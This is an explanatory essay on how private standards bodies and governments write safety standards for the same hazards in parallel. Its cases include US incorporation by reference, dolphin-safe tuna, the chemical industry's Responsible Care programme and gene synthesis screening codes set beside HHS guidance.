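# Public and Private Standards for Dangerous Technologies, Written in Parallel

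## Private standards, government rules and the problem of writing both at once

In parallel standard-setting, private bodies and governments write safety standards for the same hazard in the same period. This happens with many technologies that can injure people who never chose to use them. Trade associations and standards organisations draft requirements for firms in their field, while agencies and legislatures draft requirements with the force of law. Members of the two groups sometimes sit on the same committees. Both groups have written standards for electrical goods, factory chemicals and synthetic DNA, and both are now writing them for the largest AI models.

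The timing matters because each text can affect the other. Legislators may decide that a private standard makes a law unnecessary, and firms may have no reason to keep their own standard up to date once a law is passed. Each side may also improve its own draft by reading the other's.

### Four kinds of text

A private standard is a written safety requirement set by firms, a trade body or a standards organisation rather than a government. For example, Underwriters Laboratories, a private American testing organisation, wrote the requirements behind the small "UL" mark on phone chargers, and US federal law does not require makers of household chargers to meet them.

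Guidance comes from a government but is not legally binding. The US Department of Agriculture advises home cooks to heat chicken to 165°F, but they face no fine for ignoring the advice. A government rule has legal force, whether a legislature or an agency issues it. For example, carmakers cannot lawfully sell new cars without seat belts.

Incorporation by reference turns a private standard into law, and can do so without changing its wording. A legislature or agency cites the standard in a rule, and everyone the rule covers must then follow it. For example, a private association writes the National Electrical Code, and states and cities cite it in their own codes. An electrician who ignores it in those places breaks the law.

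The technique has two drawbacks. A citation normally fixes one edition, so the law does not change when the private body revises its standard. The standard also usually remains under copyright, so people may have to buy a document that they must obey. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews US agencies' rules, addresses both problems in its Circular A-119. OMB (2016) tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years and to work with the copyright owner on access, for instance through free read-only copies while the public comments on a proposed rule. It also accepts that an agency may have good reason to keep an older edition, for example if the newer one's benefits do not justify its compliance costs.

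### Who writes them, and how long it takes

Formal private standards take longer to produce than their reputation suggests. Standards bodies differ in detail, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarizes their procedures in six stages. The first is a proposal, whose backers must show that the work is necessary. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on the proposal for three months. It needs a simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members, and at least five of them must actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group then usually prepares the draft. An older ISO planning chart gives three years for the default track and two for an accelerated one. A trade body with a dozen members can publish without these steps as soon as its members agree.

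A US agency has more people to satisfy. According to Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, finishes a rule by collecting comments and hearing transcripts, sending a final draft to the Office of Management and Budget, and publishing the rule after White House approval. Any group that the rule harms then has 60 days to ask a court to review it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the whole process took from 15 months to 19 years for standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, with an average above seven years. Experts and officials blamed added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding standard of proof that courts apply. The average initially rose, from 70 months in the 1980s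 to 118 months in the 1990s, although OSHA issued almost the same number of standards in each decade.

OSHA is probably slower than the typical agency. In a study of 16 federal rules from several agencies, GAO found that a rule took about four years on average, with a range from roughly one year to nearly 14, but warned that its information was limited. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ISO chart either, because the chart shows planned maximums and GAO measured actual times. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for coordinating the two processes. Under the proposal that regulation follow private standards by about six months, for example, most agencies would have to start drafting long before the private text was finished.

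Guidance is usually the quickest thing a government can issue, because US agencies can generally publish it without the formal comment process. The tradeoff is that guidance lacks legal force.

### Why neither side leaves it to the other

Much of the case for private drafting is that firms know more than regulators about the hazards of their equipment. A firm learns how its equipment fails by running it every day. OSHA, according to GAO, has had to rely on time-consuming site visits for information about hazards. When OMB revised Circular A-119 in 1998, the first aim it listed was to let agencies benefit from private-sector expertise.

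Another reason is that government rules stop at the border, while products and experiments may not. A private agreement can extend to other countries, but only if people there go along with it. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, describes one that at first failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to delay publishing results on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, disliked secrecy and above all feared that others would publish if he held back. He published in April, the Columbia University group followed, and the British and German governments began secret atomic programmes.

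International trade law is meant to narrow such gaps, at least for products, by using private standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their mandatory product rules on relevant international standards that exist or whose completion is "imminent", unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A private standard can therefore constrain a government while it is still a draft.

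Governments still can't leave the whole job to private standards bodies. Someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a committee of manufacturers has no mandate to decide that for the people who live next to the factory. OMB takes roughly this position. Agencies keep the authority to set the level of protection and to balance risk against cost, but should consider private standards for things like test methods and sampling procedures. This division is sensible for mature hazards but harder to maintain for a new technology, because the choice of what to test may largely determine what counts as safe.

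### How each text can weaken the other

A private standard crowds out regulation when it makes a government rule less likely, later or weaker. Legislators have limited time, and a hazard with a published code and a list of signatories looks less urgent than one with neither. This may be harmless if the code works, but if the code is lax or the most dangerous firms never sign it, the public loses a law and gets little protection in its place.

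A government rule, in turn, makes a private standard redundant, which removes the reason to write, keep or improve it. A company that lends its engineers to a drafting committee for two years has wasted much of their time if a statute settles the same questions within one year. If firms then disband the committee, nobody may be left to revise the technical details when the law falls behind the technology.

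Yet the prospect of a law often prompts private drafting rather than stopping it. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines six past efforts by scientists or firms to control a dangerous technology themselves. The threat of regulation seemed to make such efforts more likely, although Szilard's campaign went ahead without it. Loke acknowledges that the first stage of research took only an hour or two per case and that the study focused heavily on biotechnology. Maurer also cautions that people promoting a private standard often exaggerated the danger of government intervention to win support.

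The threat of a law can prompt firms to write private standards, even though the law itself would make those standards redundant. Firms' incentive to write them depends on whether they think their text can still affect the outcome. They have a strong reason to write a credible code if it might persuade the government to hold off. If the law is coming regardless, the main benefit of writing one is influence over the law's content.

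That influence may sometimes benefit the public. When the two texts are written in parallel, each side can learn from the other's draft before its own is final. An agency can learn from a private draft which tests laboratories can run and what they cost. Firms can learn from an agency's draft which harms the government takes seriously, including harms to people who will never be their customers.

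### Private first, public first, or together

The private standard often comes first. In the late nineteenth century, American insurers could not tell what factory owners were doing to prevent fires, so they wrote detailed fire codes and hired inspectors. Underwriters Laboratories grew out of that system, and according to Maurer, government codified its standards only decades later. The physicists' embargo followed a similar path after its bad start. Scientists asked the US War Department to impose censorship, but it refused and told them to do it themselves. In 1940 a committee at the National Academy of Sciences persuaded journal editors to send it fission papers before publication, and in 1946 the government wrote restrictions on nuclear research into law. Molecular biologists' precautions became government requirements much faster. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on precautions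 for recombinant DNA, which combines material from different organisms, and Loke reports that the National Institutes of Health then made the recommendations a condition of funding. When the private standard comes first, the government has a tested text to start from, but the public depends on volunteers until the government acts, which took decades in the case of fire codes.

In the public-first order, the government writes its rule before a private body writes the standard that fills in the detail. The European Union deliberately uses this order for products such as toys and machinery. The law sets essential safety requirements, and standards bodies then write technical specifications that manufacturers can use to show compliance. Redundancy is less of a worry here because the law leaves the technical detail to the private standard. The weakness is that the government rule can become outdated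 while private bodies keep revising their standards. Some experts told GAO that Congress should let OSHA update a group of outdated health standards at once, using industry consensus standards as support, instead of analysing each hazard separately.

Interference and the exchange of information should both be strongest when private bodies and government draft at the same time. The closest historical example is the codes that gene synthesis companies wrote while US officials prepared guidance on the same subject. But cases are hard to classify because publication dates don't show when drafting began. The usual measure is the lag between the publication of a private standard and the government rule that follows it. If the lag is one year, an agency that needed the four years GAO found on average would have begun three years before the standard came out. Motives also make the order harder to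 determine. On Loke's reading, a large part of the motive for Asilomar was to avoid regulation by outsiders, so expected government rules were already shaping what looks like a private initiative that government later took up.

### The American default

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, orders all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policy objectives. An agency may depart from this if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must then explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Department of Energy's summary of the Act, also titled *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, traces the policy to the 1980s, when OMB's Circular A-119 began to shift the government from developing its own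 standards to using other people's. OMB's list, *Circulars*, shows the 2016 revision of A-119 as the latest version.

The Act takes the agency's objectives as given and concerns the technical text that serves them, so it does not express a preference for self-regulation over law. An agency that incorporates a private standard by reference complies with the Act and is still regulating. The exception is also broad. In the circular, "impractical" covers a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual, or less useful than another, so an agency that finds a private standard too weak may lawfully write its own.

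OMB's circular tells an agency not to develop its own standard if a voluntary consensus body is already working on one that would probably be practical and ready in time. The agency should join the work, or at least monitor it. Its officials may debate, vote and even chair committees, and their participation does not commit the agency to the result. ASTM International welcomed the circular's 2016 revision as confirmation that government should be "a partner in standards development, not a competitor", a view in which it has an obvious interest as one of the largest private standards bodies.

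The approach handles redundancy fairly well, since firms have good reason to work on a standard that may become law. It protects less well against crowding out, because a committee could keep promising a suitable text while the agency waits. The instruction's only safeguard is the agency's own judgement of whether the standard will arrive in time. Firms also have more reason to try to capture the private drafting process, because a firm that controls the draft may end up writing the public rule.

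OMB guards against capture through its definition of a consensus body. The body's process must be open to interested parties, involve a broad range of them without letting any single interest dominate, and provide due process and appeals. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. A code that a handful of companies draft among themselves would fail these tests, even if its contents were good. An agency could still use such a code where no suitable consensus standard exists, but it would have no duty to prefer it or wait for it. The circular does not apply to Congress, which can write a safety law regardless of what any private committee is drafting.

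## How a private standard binds firms without a law

The government doesn't fine a firm for breaking a private standard, so the firm has little reason to comply unless something else makes breaking it expensive. Large customers can take their orders elsewhere, insurers can raise premiums, courts can award damages, and governments can threaten to write a rule themselves. A legislature that holds back because a private code exists is relying on whichever of these pressures supports that code, and they differ a lot in strength.

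### Customers, insurers, courts and regulators

*The New Self-Governance* (Maurer 2017) traces most of the strong private standards since the 1980s to large retailers and manufacturers. These companies had built supply chains that let them hold distant suppliers to a set price and quality, and they could use the same supply chains to enforce rules about fishing methods or food safety. A buyer needs no legal authority to do this, because it can stop ordering from suppliers who ignore the standard.

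Large buyers also have a reason to check whether suppliers meet the standard. Maurer draws on the economist Carl Shapiro's model of firms that charge extra for high standards while secretly ignoring them. In that model, enforcement works only if customers discover cheating at once, or if the extra income from staying honest is worth more over time than the gain from cheating. Auditors face a similar temptation, because they can keep collecting fees while quietly cutting back on inspections. A supermarket chain can catch a dishonest supplier more easily than its shoppers can, and it stands to lose market share if a newspaper exposes the supplier first.

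Insurers can inspect the firms they cover, as the American fire insurers did. V. Engelhardt and Maurer write in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* that such audits also protect an insurer against attracting mainly careless firms. This approach suits fire insurance because factory owners want cover for their own buildings. When the likely victims are strangers, a firm mainly needs insurance against what a court might make it pay, so insurers' influence is likely to be weak wherever liability is weak.

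Liability can also bind firms directly, because a court can compare a defendant's conduct with a published standard, and a firm that ignored the standard may look negligent. But membership of a scheme can also serve as a defence. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that a firm accused of environmental damage could cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. This makes a scheme most attractive to the firms most likely to be sued, whether or not joining makes them safer.

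The threat of regulation can push firms to write a standard, but it may not produce a strict one. Maurer argues that governments seldom coerce firms into self-governance unless regulators feel strongly about the issue, and then they leave firms little discretion. In their review of earlier research, v. Engelhardt and Maurer conclude that schemes that rely on existing or threatened regulation usually depart only slightly from the government's goals. They think standards enforced by customers can go much further.

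### Why a critical mass of buyers is enough

Customer pressure doesn't work everywhere. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Maurer writes that self-governance seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins. Fixed costs are those a firm must pay however little it sells, such as equipment and training. A firm with thin margins needs high sales to cover its fixed costs. If a big customer leaves, the supplier's cost per unit jumps, and it may have to raise prices and lose still more sales. The customer only has to find another vendor and perhaps pay a slightly higher price.

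The same conditions explain why the big customers need not all agree. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $5 million a year and earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales after its other expenses. It needs $50 million in annual sales to break even. If the buyers who don't care about the standard spend only $40 million a year in total, they can't support even one supplier, so they have to buy the compliant product like everyone else. Maurer compares this to a voting rule. Once enough purchasing power backs a standard, the dissenters must accept it or leave the industry. The threshold depends on the structure of the market.

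The lumber market has examples on both sides of the threshold. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot announced that it intended, in the long term, to buy only wood that met the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification body organised by the World Wildlife Fund. Other home improvement chains soon followed. Homebuilding is more competitive, and homebuilders kept buying from small landowners at the lowest available price.

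A private standard also depends on buyers spending money on compliant goods. In the coffee industry, Kraft, Nestlé and other companies agreed to develop a common code for growers, but western companies' demand for compliant coffee reached only about a fifth of the supply. Maurer warns that growers could stop investing and let compliance lapse.

These examples fit the three conditions, but they are a weak test. Maurer built his theory from six of the best-studied private initiatives, and researchers are less likely to study initiatives that collapsed early.

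### A model of buyers who choose the standard

The argument about critical mass rests partly on an economic model in a 2012 working paper by v. Engelhardt and Maurer. The paper is labelled "Work in Progress" and lacks some of its proofs.

In the model, upstream firms sell a "dual use" product, which can serve civilian research or help someone make a weapon. Downstream firms buy it for research, as drug companies buy synthetic DNA. In the first stage, the downstream firms choose a precaution level, r, that every supplier must meet. It might represent how carefully suppliers screen customers. In the second stage, prices and quantities settle in both markets, and firms take their profits. Downstream firms can foresee this, so they consider its effect on prices when they choose r.

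A higher r reduces the probability of a disaster, ρ(r), with diminishing returns, and raises the cost of production. If a disaster would cost society L, and courts would make the responsible supplier pay all of it, each of the m suppliers expects to pay ρ(r)L/m. This amount doesn't depend on sales volume, because a terrorist needs to obtain the material only once. The risk therefore acts like a fixed cost, which gives large customers even more leverage over suppliers.

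Downstream firms have something else to fear, which the authors call regulatory backlash. After a disaster, the government might overreact and shut down the whole technology. The probability of avoiding this, τ(r), rises with precaution. A downstream firm's expected profit is

τ(r) × [σηW − R]

where σ is the chance that its research succeeds, W is the resulting product's value to society, η is the share of that value the firm keeps, and R is its research cost, including what it pays the supplier.

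With full liability and no backlash, downstream firms choose the level of precaution that is best for society. Suppliers' prices then include the expected damage from a disaster, so the level of precaution that gives buyers the lowest price also has the lowest total cost. With incomplete liability, the price leaves out part of the damage and buyers choose too little precaution.

A simplified example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a disaster costs $100 million, each unit of precaution r costs the industry $1 million, and the risk of disaster follows the paper's illustrative function, ρ(r) = 1/(1 + r). The total cost is lowest at r = 9, where the industry spends $9 million on precaution and the expected damage is $10 million. If courts make firms pay only a quarter of the damage, the industry's cheapest choice is r = 4, and the expected damage doubles to $20 million.

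According to v. Engelhardt and Maurer, fear of a backlash worsens the shortfall in precaution caused by weak liability. In the example, suppose a disaster would also end an industry worth $96 million to society, of which firms keep a quarter, $24 million. Firms then have $49 million at stake and raise precaution from 4 to 6. But society has $196 million at stake, so the best level rises from 9 to 13. The gap between the firms' precaution and the best level grows from 5 to 7, even though firms are more careful.

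The paper supports this claim with a verbal argument rather than a proof, and the claim may not hold in every case. If the firms in the example kept the industry's entire value, they would choose a precaution level of 10, and the gap would shrink to 3. The paper similarly finds that downstream firms with more market power demand precaution closer to the social optimum, because they keep more of the value that a shutdown would destroy. Under full liability, the gap disappears when they keep all of that value. This is an uncomfortable way to obtain safety, because consumers would then gain nothing from the product.

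The result also applies only to an excessive reaction after a disaster. It doesn't show that firms would ignore the prospect of a sensible rule beforehand, which is what people usually mean by the threat of regulation.

The paper contradicts itself on whether established suppliers can use a standard to keep competitors out. The abstract says that they may deter entry by proposing a high standard, but the body argues that they would propose a low one. According to the body, strict precautions reduce each supplier's expected liability, which is a fixed cost, so a smaller firm can break even. An incumbent that wants to remain the only supplier would therefore prefer a lax standard. If newcomers ask for a stricter one, customers can infer that it is affordable. The paper illustrates this with a graph of one incumbent and one possible entrant, but in place of the proof it has the note "formal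 proof to be added".

The low-standard argument depends on precaution raising the cost of each unit sold. Many real standards instead impose large fixed costs, which fall hardest on small firms. Maurer's later article reports that a fishery can pay up to $500,000 for a certification plan, and that private food standards have driven many small farmers out of the market. In industries like these, the abstract's version could be more accurate.

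In the last part of the model, buyers again disagree about how much precaution they want. Large downstream firms often have more to lose from a disaster than small ones and may want a stricter standard. They can impose it through what the paper calls a "single homing clause", which requires a supplier to apply the standard to all its sales, including those to other customers. A supplier that lowers its standard to serve small buyers loses its large customers and may no longer cover its costs. The US government used its purchasing power in a similar way when it pushed at least one foreign manufacturer, Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, to adopt a company-wide policy for screening customers. The paper suggests that uniformly high standards are a common outcome, but its graphical example shows only that they are possible.

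### Dolphin-safe tuna

Canned tuna is probably the clearest case of customers imposing a standard. In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim with dolphins, so fishing crews set their nets around both, and many dolphins died before the crews could release them. In the late 1980s some American consumers boycotted tuna over these deaths. Danaher and Mark recount that on 12 April 1990 H.J. Heinz, which owned the canner StarKist, promised to sell only dolphin-safe tuna within three months. StarKist's two main rivals, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, made similar pledges within hours.

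The USDA Economic Research Service puts the three companies' combined share of the US canned tuna market at 84 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1990) put it at about 75 percent at the time of the pledge. By either estimate, a fishing fleet that refused the standard lost most of the American market. Maurer says economies of scale made it cheaper for fleets to apply the higher standard to everything than to keep separate operations for less demanding customers. Twenty years later, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined the scheme, which required them to pay for inspections by Earth Island Institute, the campaign group that developed the standard with StarKist.

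Maurer reports that worldwide dolphin deaths from fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. It is hard to know how much of that decline the private standard caused. The Marine Mammal Protection Act had limited killing by US boats since 1972, and the USDA researchers note that deaths dropped substantially long before the canners introduced their labels. The United States also banned imports from countries whose fleets killed more dolphins than its own. In 1992 it joined an international agreement that set limits on deaths, and it banned the sale of dolphin-unsafe tuna. Observers that the government required on US boats also helped canners identify which tuna met the private standard.

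Recent figures give another reason for doubt. IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025), from the body that oversees tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, estimates that the fishery killed 859 dolphins in 2024. Large vessels still set their nets around dolphins 10,554 times that year, a method the private standard forbids altogether, and 96.1 percent of those sets killed none. Much of the improvement in the eastern Pacific must therefore have come from crews learning to release dolphins, under a treaty with limits for each vessel and observers on every trip by a large vessel.

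The case gives stronger evidence that a private standard can survive a weaker official one. A federal law passed late in 1990 defined "dolphin-safe" much as the canners did. In 1997 Congress changed the definition to allow nets around dolphins as long as no dolphins died, partly to satisfy countries that wanted to export tuna to the United States. The major canners and several grocery and restaurant chains kept the older definition, and two dolphin-safe logos appeared on the market. Earth Island Institute, which campaigned against the change, claimed that companies and import associations covering over 90 percent of the world's canned tuna markets rejected the weaker standard.

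The private rule still mattered alongside the official one because shoppers could punish a canner that relaxed its policy. After Mexico complained, a trade panel ruled the US import ban illegal, but canners could still choose which tuna to buy. The label remained in dispute for years. According to Earth Island Institute, Mexico's challenges at the World Trade Organization ultimately failed, and US law now bars the label on tuna caught by encircling dolphins.

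### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried to raise its standards but gave no one the job of punishing firms that fell short. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The association required every member to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

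The codes required firms to set up procedures but did not specify how far they must cut pollution. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote their study in 2000, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

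King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They collected data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. Plants that emitted more than predicted counted as dirtier than their peers. This method let them compare members with non-members without penalising firms for running large plants.

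Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

The evidence that membership slowed progress is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test drew on less data, because it relied on firms that joined or left during the period. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start. They may also have done better on worker accidents, which the study did not measure. The safer conclusion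 is that King and Lenox found no sign that membership improved firms' emissions.

They attribute this to opportunism. A firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. The programme also protected the industry's reputation rather than a resource that members depended on. Fishermen who overfish eventually catch less, but a chemical company can pollute and still benefit if the trade association persuades the public that the industry has changed.

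The nuclear power industry faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident, and had better results. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the industry's private safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful. The institute had fewer firms to supervise, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A threat of regulation works much better if the regulator can carry it out against the one firm that falls short. The chemical companies feared regulation too, but a new law would have applied to careful and careless firms alike, so each firm could leave the effort to others.

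The chemical industry later added some of the missing enforcement. It made independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry also created a system for disciplining firms that failed to comply. He says his more recent research "seems to suggest" a positive effect, but he has a stake in the reforms because he credits his own study with helping to bring them about.

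## Gene synthesis: private codes and government guidance written side by side

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher types the sequence of a gene into a supplier's website and pays by credit card. The company builds the strand from chemical units called nucleotides, checks it, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and ships the result by express mail. Jonathan Tucker counted some 50 such companies, mainly in the United States, Germany and China, in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Their customers use the DNA to study how cells work and to develop vaccines and medicines.

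Gene synthesis could also help someone build a pathogen. In 2002 scientists recreated poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so restricting access to natural samples might no longer be enough to prevent misuse. Suppliers therefore screen both orders and buyers. Sequence screening compares an order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. Customer screening confirms who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product.

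Blue Heron Biotechnology, a supplier in Washington State, was one of the first to screen both customers and sequences. It initially checked only customers, then added sequence screening after the anthrax letters of 2001. When its software found a close match to a pathogen, a staff expert assessed the risk, confirmed the customer's identity and verified the intended use. By 2010 the company had flagged many orders, nearly all from people developing vaccines or doing basic research, and its reviewers had found no customers with malicious intent.

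### Two private codes and a government draft

By the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers screened their orders, but each had its own method and a few firms refused to screen. In the summer of 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to make their practices more consistent. They worked with the FBI, and from October 2007 companies had an agreed way to report suspicious orders to the bureau. But the consortium ran on volunteer labour and gradually became inactive.

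Five German companies formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. A year later the IASB invited gene synthesis experts from Europe and the United States to a workshop in Munich to discuss a common code of conduct. The IASB's members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the cost of a screening system. By mid-2008 they were circulating a draft of the code.

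The US government had already started on its own guidance. In December 2006 a federal advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the government develop screening standards and require suppliers to follow them. The White House convened a working group of several agencies in June 2007. The group decided to write voluntary guidelines, rather than the binding rules the board had recommended, and test them for a few years.

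Industry and government never formally coordinated their work, but Tucker reports that they talked enough to keep the texts largely compatible. American officials also attended the meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 November 2009 at which the IASB finished its code. According to Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, Robert Mikulak of the State Department said there that the code resembled the government's forthcoming guidelines, apart from some details.

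The companies had more trouble agreeing with one another. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed to drop human reviewers and let software check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. The method would have been fast and cheap, but other companies objected that it would catch less than their existing methods. The two firms backed away from the proposal by September, then held secret meetings with other large suppliers about an alternative to the IASB's code.

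All five IASB members endorsed the finished code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon adopted it too. Blue Heron and GENEART declined, objecting that the code left technical details to an expert group that would not answer to the participating companies.

About two weeks after the Cambridge meeting, Blue Heron, GENEART, DNA2.0 and two other large suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had its own screening protocol. The five members held more than 80 percent of the world market for synthetic genes. On 27 November the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the government's draft. Suppliers could now choose among three written standards, all introduced that month.

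This was a standards war, in which rival standards compete for adopters. Stephen Maurer, who had helped to formulate the IASB code, used that term when he told Lok that the war would be over if enough companies joined the code. Because he worked on one side of this contest, his theory that big customers can enforce private standards is a participant's view, and his judgements about gene synthesis need support from other people. Tucker and Lok support his account of the main events, but Tucker is less independent on enforcement, where he quotes Maurer and largely agrees with him.

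The IGSC's large firms had most of the market, but they had written their protocol in private, while the IASB had let any interested firm take part. Smaller companies worried that the IGSC would ignore them when it revised the protocol, since only members had a say. The IGSC would probably fail OMB's tests for a consensus body, so federal agencies had no duty to prefer its protocol to a text of their own.

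### What the three texts required

HHS revised its draft after receiving 22 responses. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (Federal Register, 2010), took effect on 13 October 2010. The table compares it with the two private codes. The Select Agent List, which had 82 entries at the time, is the federal list of pathogens and toxins that people may possess only under strict rules.

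| | IASB code (November 2009) | IGSC protocol (November 2009) | Final US guidance (October 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders screened | Orders for synthetic DNA, before the company fills them | The complete sequence of every gene order | Every order for double-stranded DNA |
| Basis for comparison | Lists of pathogens, such as the Select Agent List | Public sequence databanks, plus a planned database drawn from several national lists | A public databank, with a flag for the best match to a listed agent |
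| Who reviews a match | A molecular biologist or similar expert | A human expert | The supplier, which can consult the FBI |
| Customer checks | People verify the customer's legitimacy before the company fills a flagged order | Customer screening, with "enhanced" checks after a match | Identity and government watch lists for every order, with more checks after a match or warning sign |

Under both the IGSC protocol and the final guidance, suppliers should keep records for at least eight years, the time US prosecutors have to bring charges for the relevant crime. Tucker found the two private codes "remarkably similar" overall, with only a few minor differences in substance.

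One of the two main objections to the government's draft was that it covered only orders of at least 200 base pairs, the paired units that make up double-stranded DNA. Many commenters saw no scientific reason for the cutoff and pointed out that most suppliers already screened all orders. HHS agreed and dropped the cutoff.

The other objection was to the "best match" method, in which software searches GenBank, a public National Institutes of Health database, for the known sequence closest to the order. The software flags the order if that sequence belongs to an agent on the official list. Critics at a January 2010 workshop on the draft, held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, accepted that the method was simple and easy to use. But they considered it weaker than either private code because it was not designed to find dangerous pathogens outside the list. Commenters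 also told HHS that some companies already had more robust methods.

HHS kept the best-match method anyway. It replied that nobody yet had clear criteria for identifying other dangerous sequences consistently, or a database that contained even most of them. Its main aim was also narrower than the companies', since it wanted to stop people from using synthesis to obtain agents that existing law already restricted. Suppliers could still use any method they judged equal or better.

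Both the draft and final versions of the government guidance were weaker than the two private codes at finding dangerous sequences, but the guidance as a whole was not weaker. After HHS removed the length cutoff, the guidance covered as many double-stranded DNA orders as the IGSC protocol, and its customer checks were at least as detailed. It also applied to every supplier of such DNA, including those that weren't businesses, while each private code applied only to companies that signed it.

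The private and federal rules for the most dangerous orders are harder to rank. The IGSC protocol required members to reject any order that encoded an infectious virus or functional toxin on the Select Agent List. Federal rules let a supplier fill such an order only if it had registered with the government and obtained approval for the transfer. The IGSC protocol was stricter, but the government could punish a company that broke the federal rules.

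Some critics worried mainly about the guidance's effect on the private codes. One workshop participant warned that companies that favoured fast, cheap screening would adopt best match as soon as the government endorsed it. Competitors would then have to follow, and the whole industry would screen less thoroughly. Liability law could have added to this pressure. Tucker thought that a company that followed official guidelines would have a good defence if someone misused its product, so it might gain little legal protection by doing more.

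There is little sign that this happened. When HHS replaced the guidance in 2023, its preparedness office said the vast majority of suppliers already did screening similar to what the new, broader version recommended. The office based this on conversations with companies rather than tests, so the screening may have been less thorough than it believed.

### Screening without penalties

None of the three texts carried a fine. The IASB planned to award compliant companies a seal of approval, certify them every year and investigate complaints. It also considered sending them fake orders to test their screening. These plans would have avoided the main weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in which members graded themselves.

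The IASB also hoped that customers would help with enforcement. AstraZeneca, a large drug company, already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines. Tucker expected this pressure to grow, because high-volume suppliers were driving out smaller ones and would compete for the same few big customers. He also argued that screening added little to a supplier's costs, so a company that skipped it could not cut its prices by much.

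In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, the chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, says screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away revenue. He adds that a supplier that doesn't screen may win the order. He calls the IGSC's system useful but "largely an honor system".

Gammack has an interest in saying this, since a law would impose costs on rivals that his company already bears. Still, his complaint is plausible. A drug company that fears a scandal may insist on suppliers that screen carefully, but a small laboratory that wants its DNA quickly has less reason to. Enough such laboratories could keep a careless supplier in business. Tucker was probably right that there were too few illicit orders to support such a supplier, but he assumed it would have no honest customers.

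### From guidance to a condition of funding

HHS promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly. It published the replacement, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), 13 years after the original. HHS had asked for comments on a revision in August 2020 and published a draft in April 2022. The revision took more than three years, nearly as long as the four years GAO found for an average federal rule, even though guidance is supposed to be quicker.

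The new guidance covered RNA as well as DNA, single strands as well as double strands, and benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA or RNA inside a laboratory. It also gave customers responsibilities, such as keeping records when they pass material to colleagues. Most importantly, HHS accepted the criticism of 2010. It still treated a best match to a listed agent as the minimum test, but now recommended that suppliers also screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as soon as practical.

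The new text was less demanding than the old one in two respects. HHS brought back a minimum length for screening of 200 nucleotides and recommended lowering it to 50 within three years. It also cut the recommended period for keeping records of orders that contain a sequence of concern to at least three years, though it encouraged eight years where this wasn't an undue burden. HHS may have accepted these looser terms because it was asking many more organisations to take part, including some that had never screened before.

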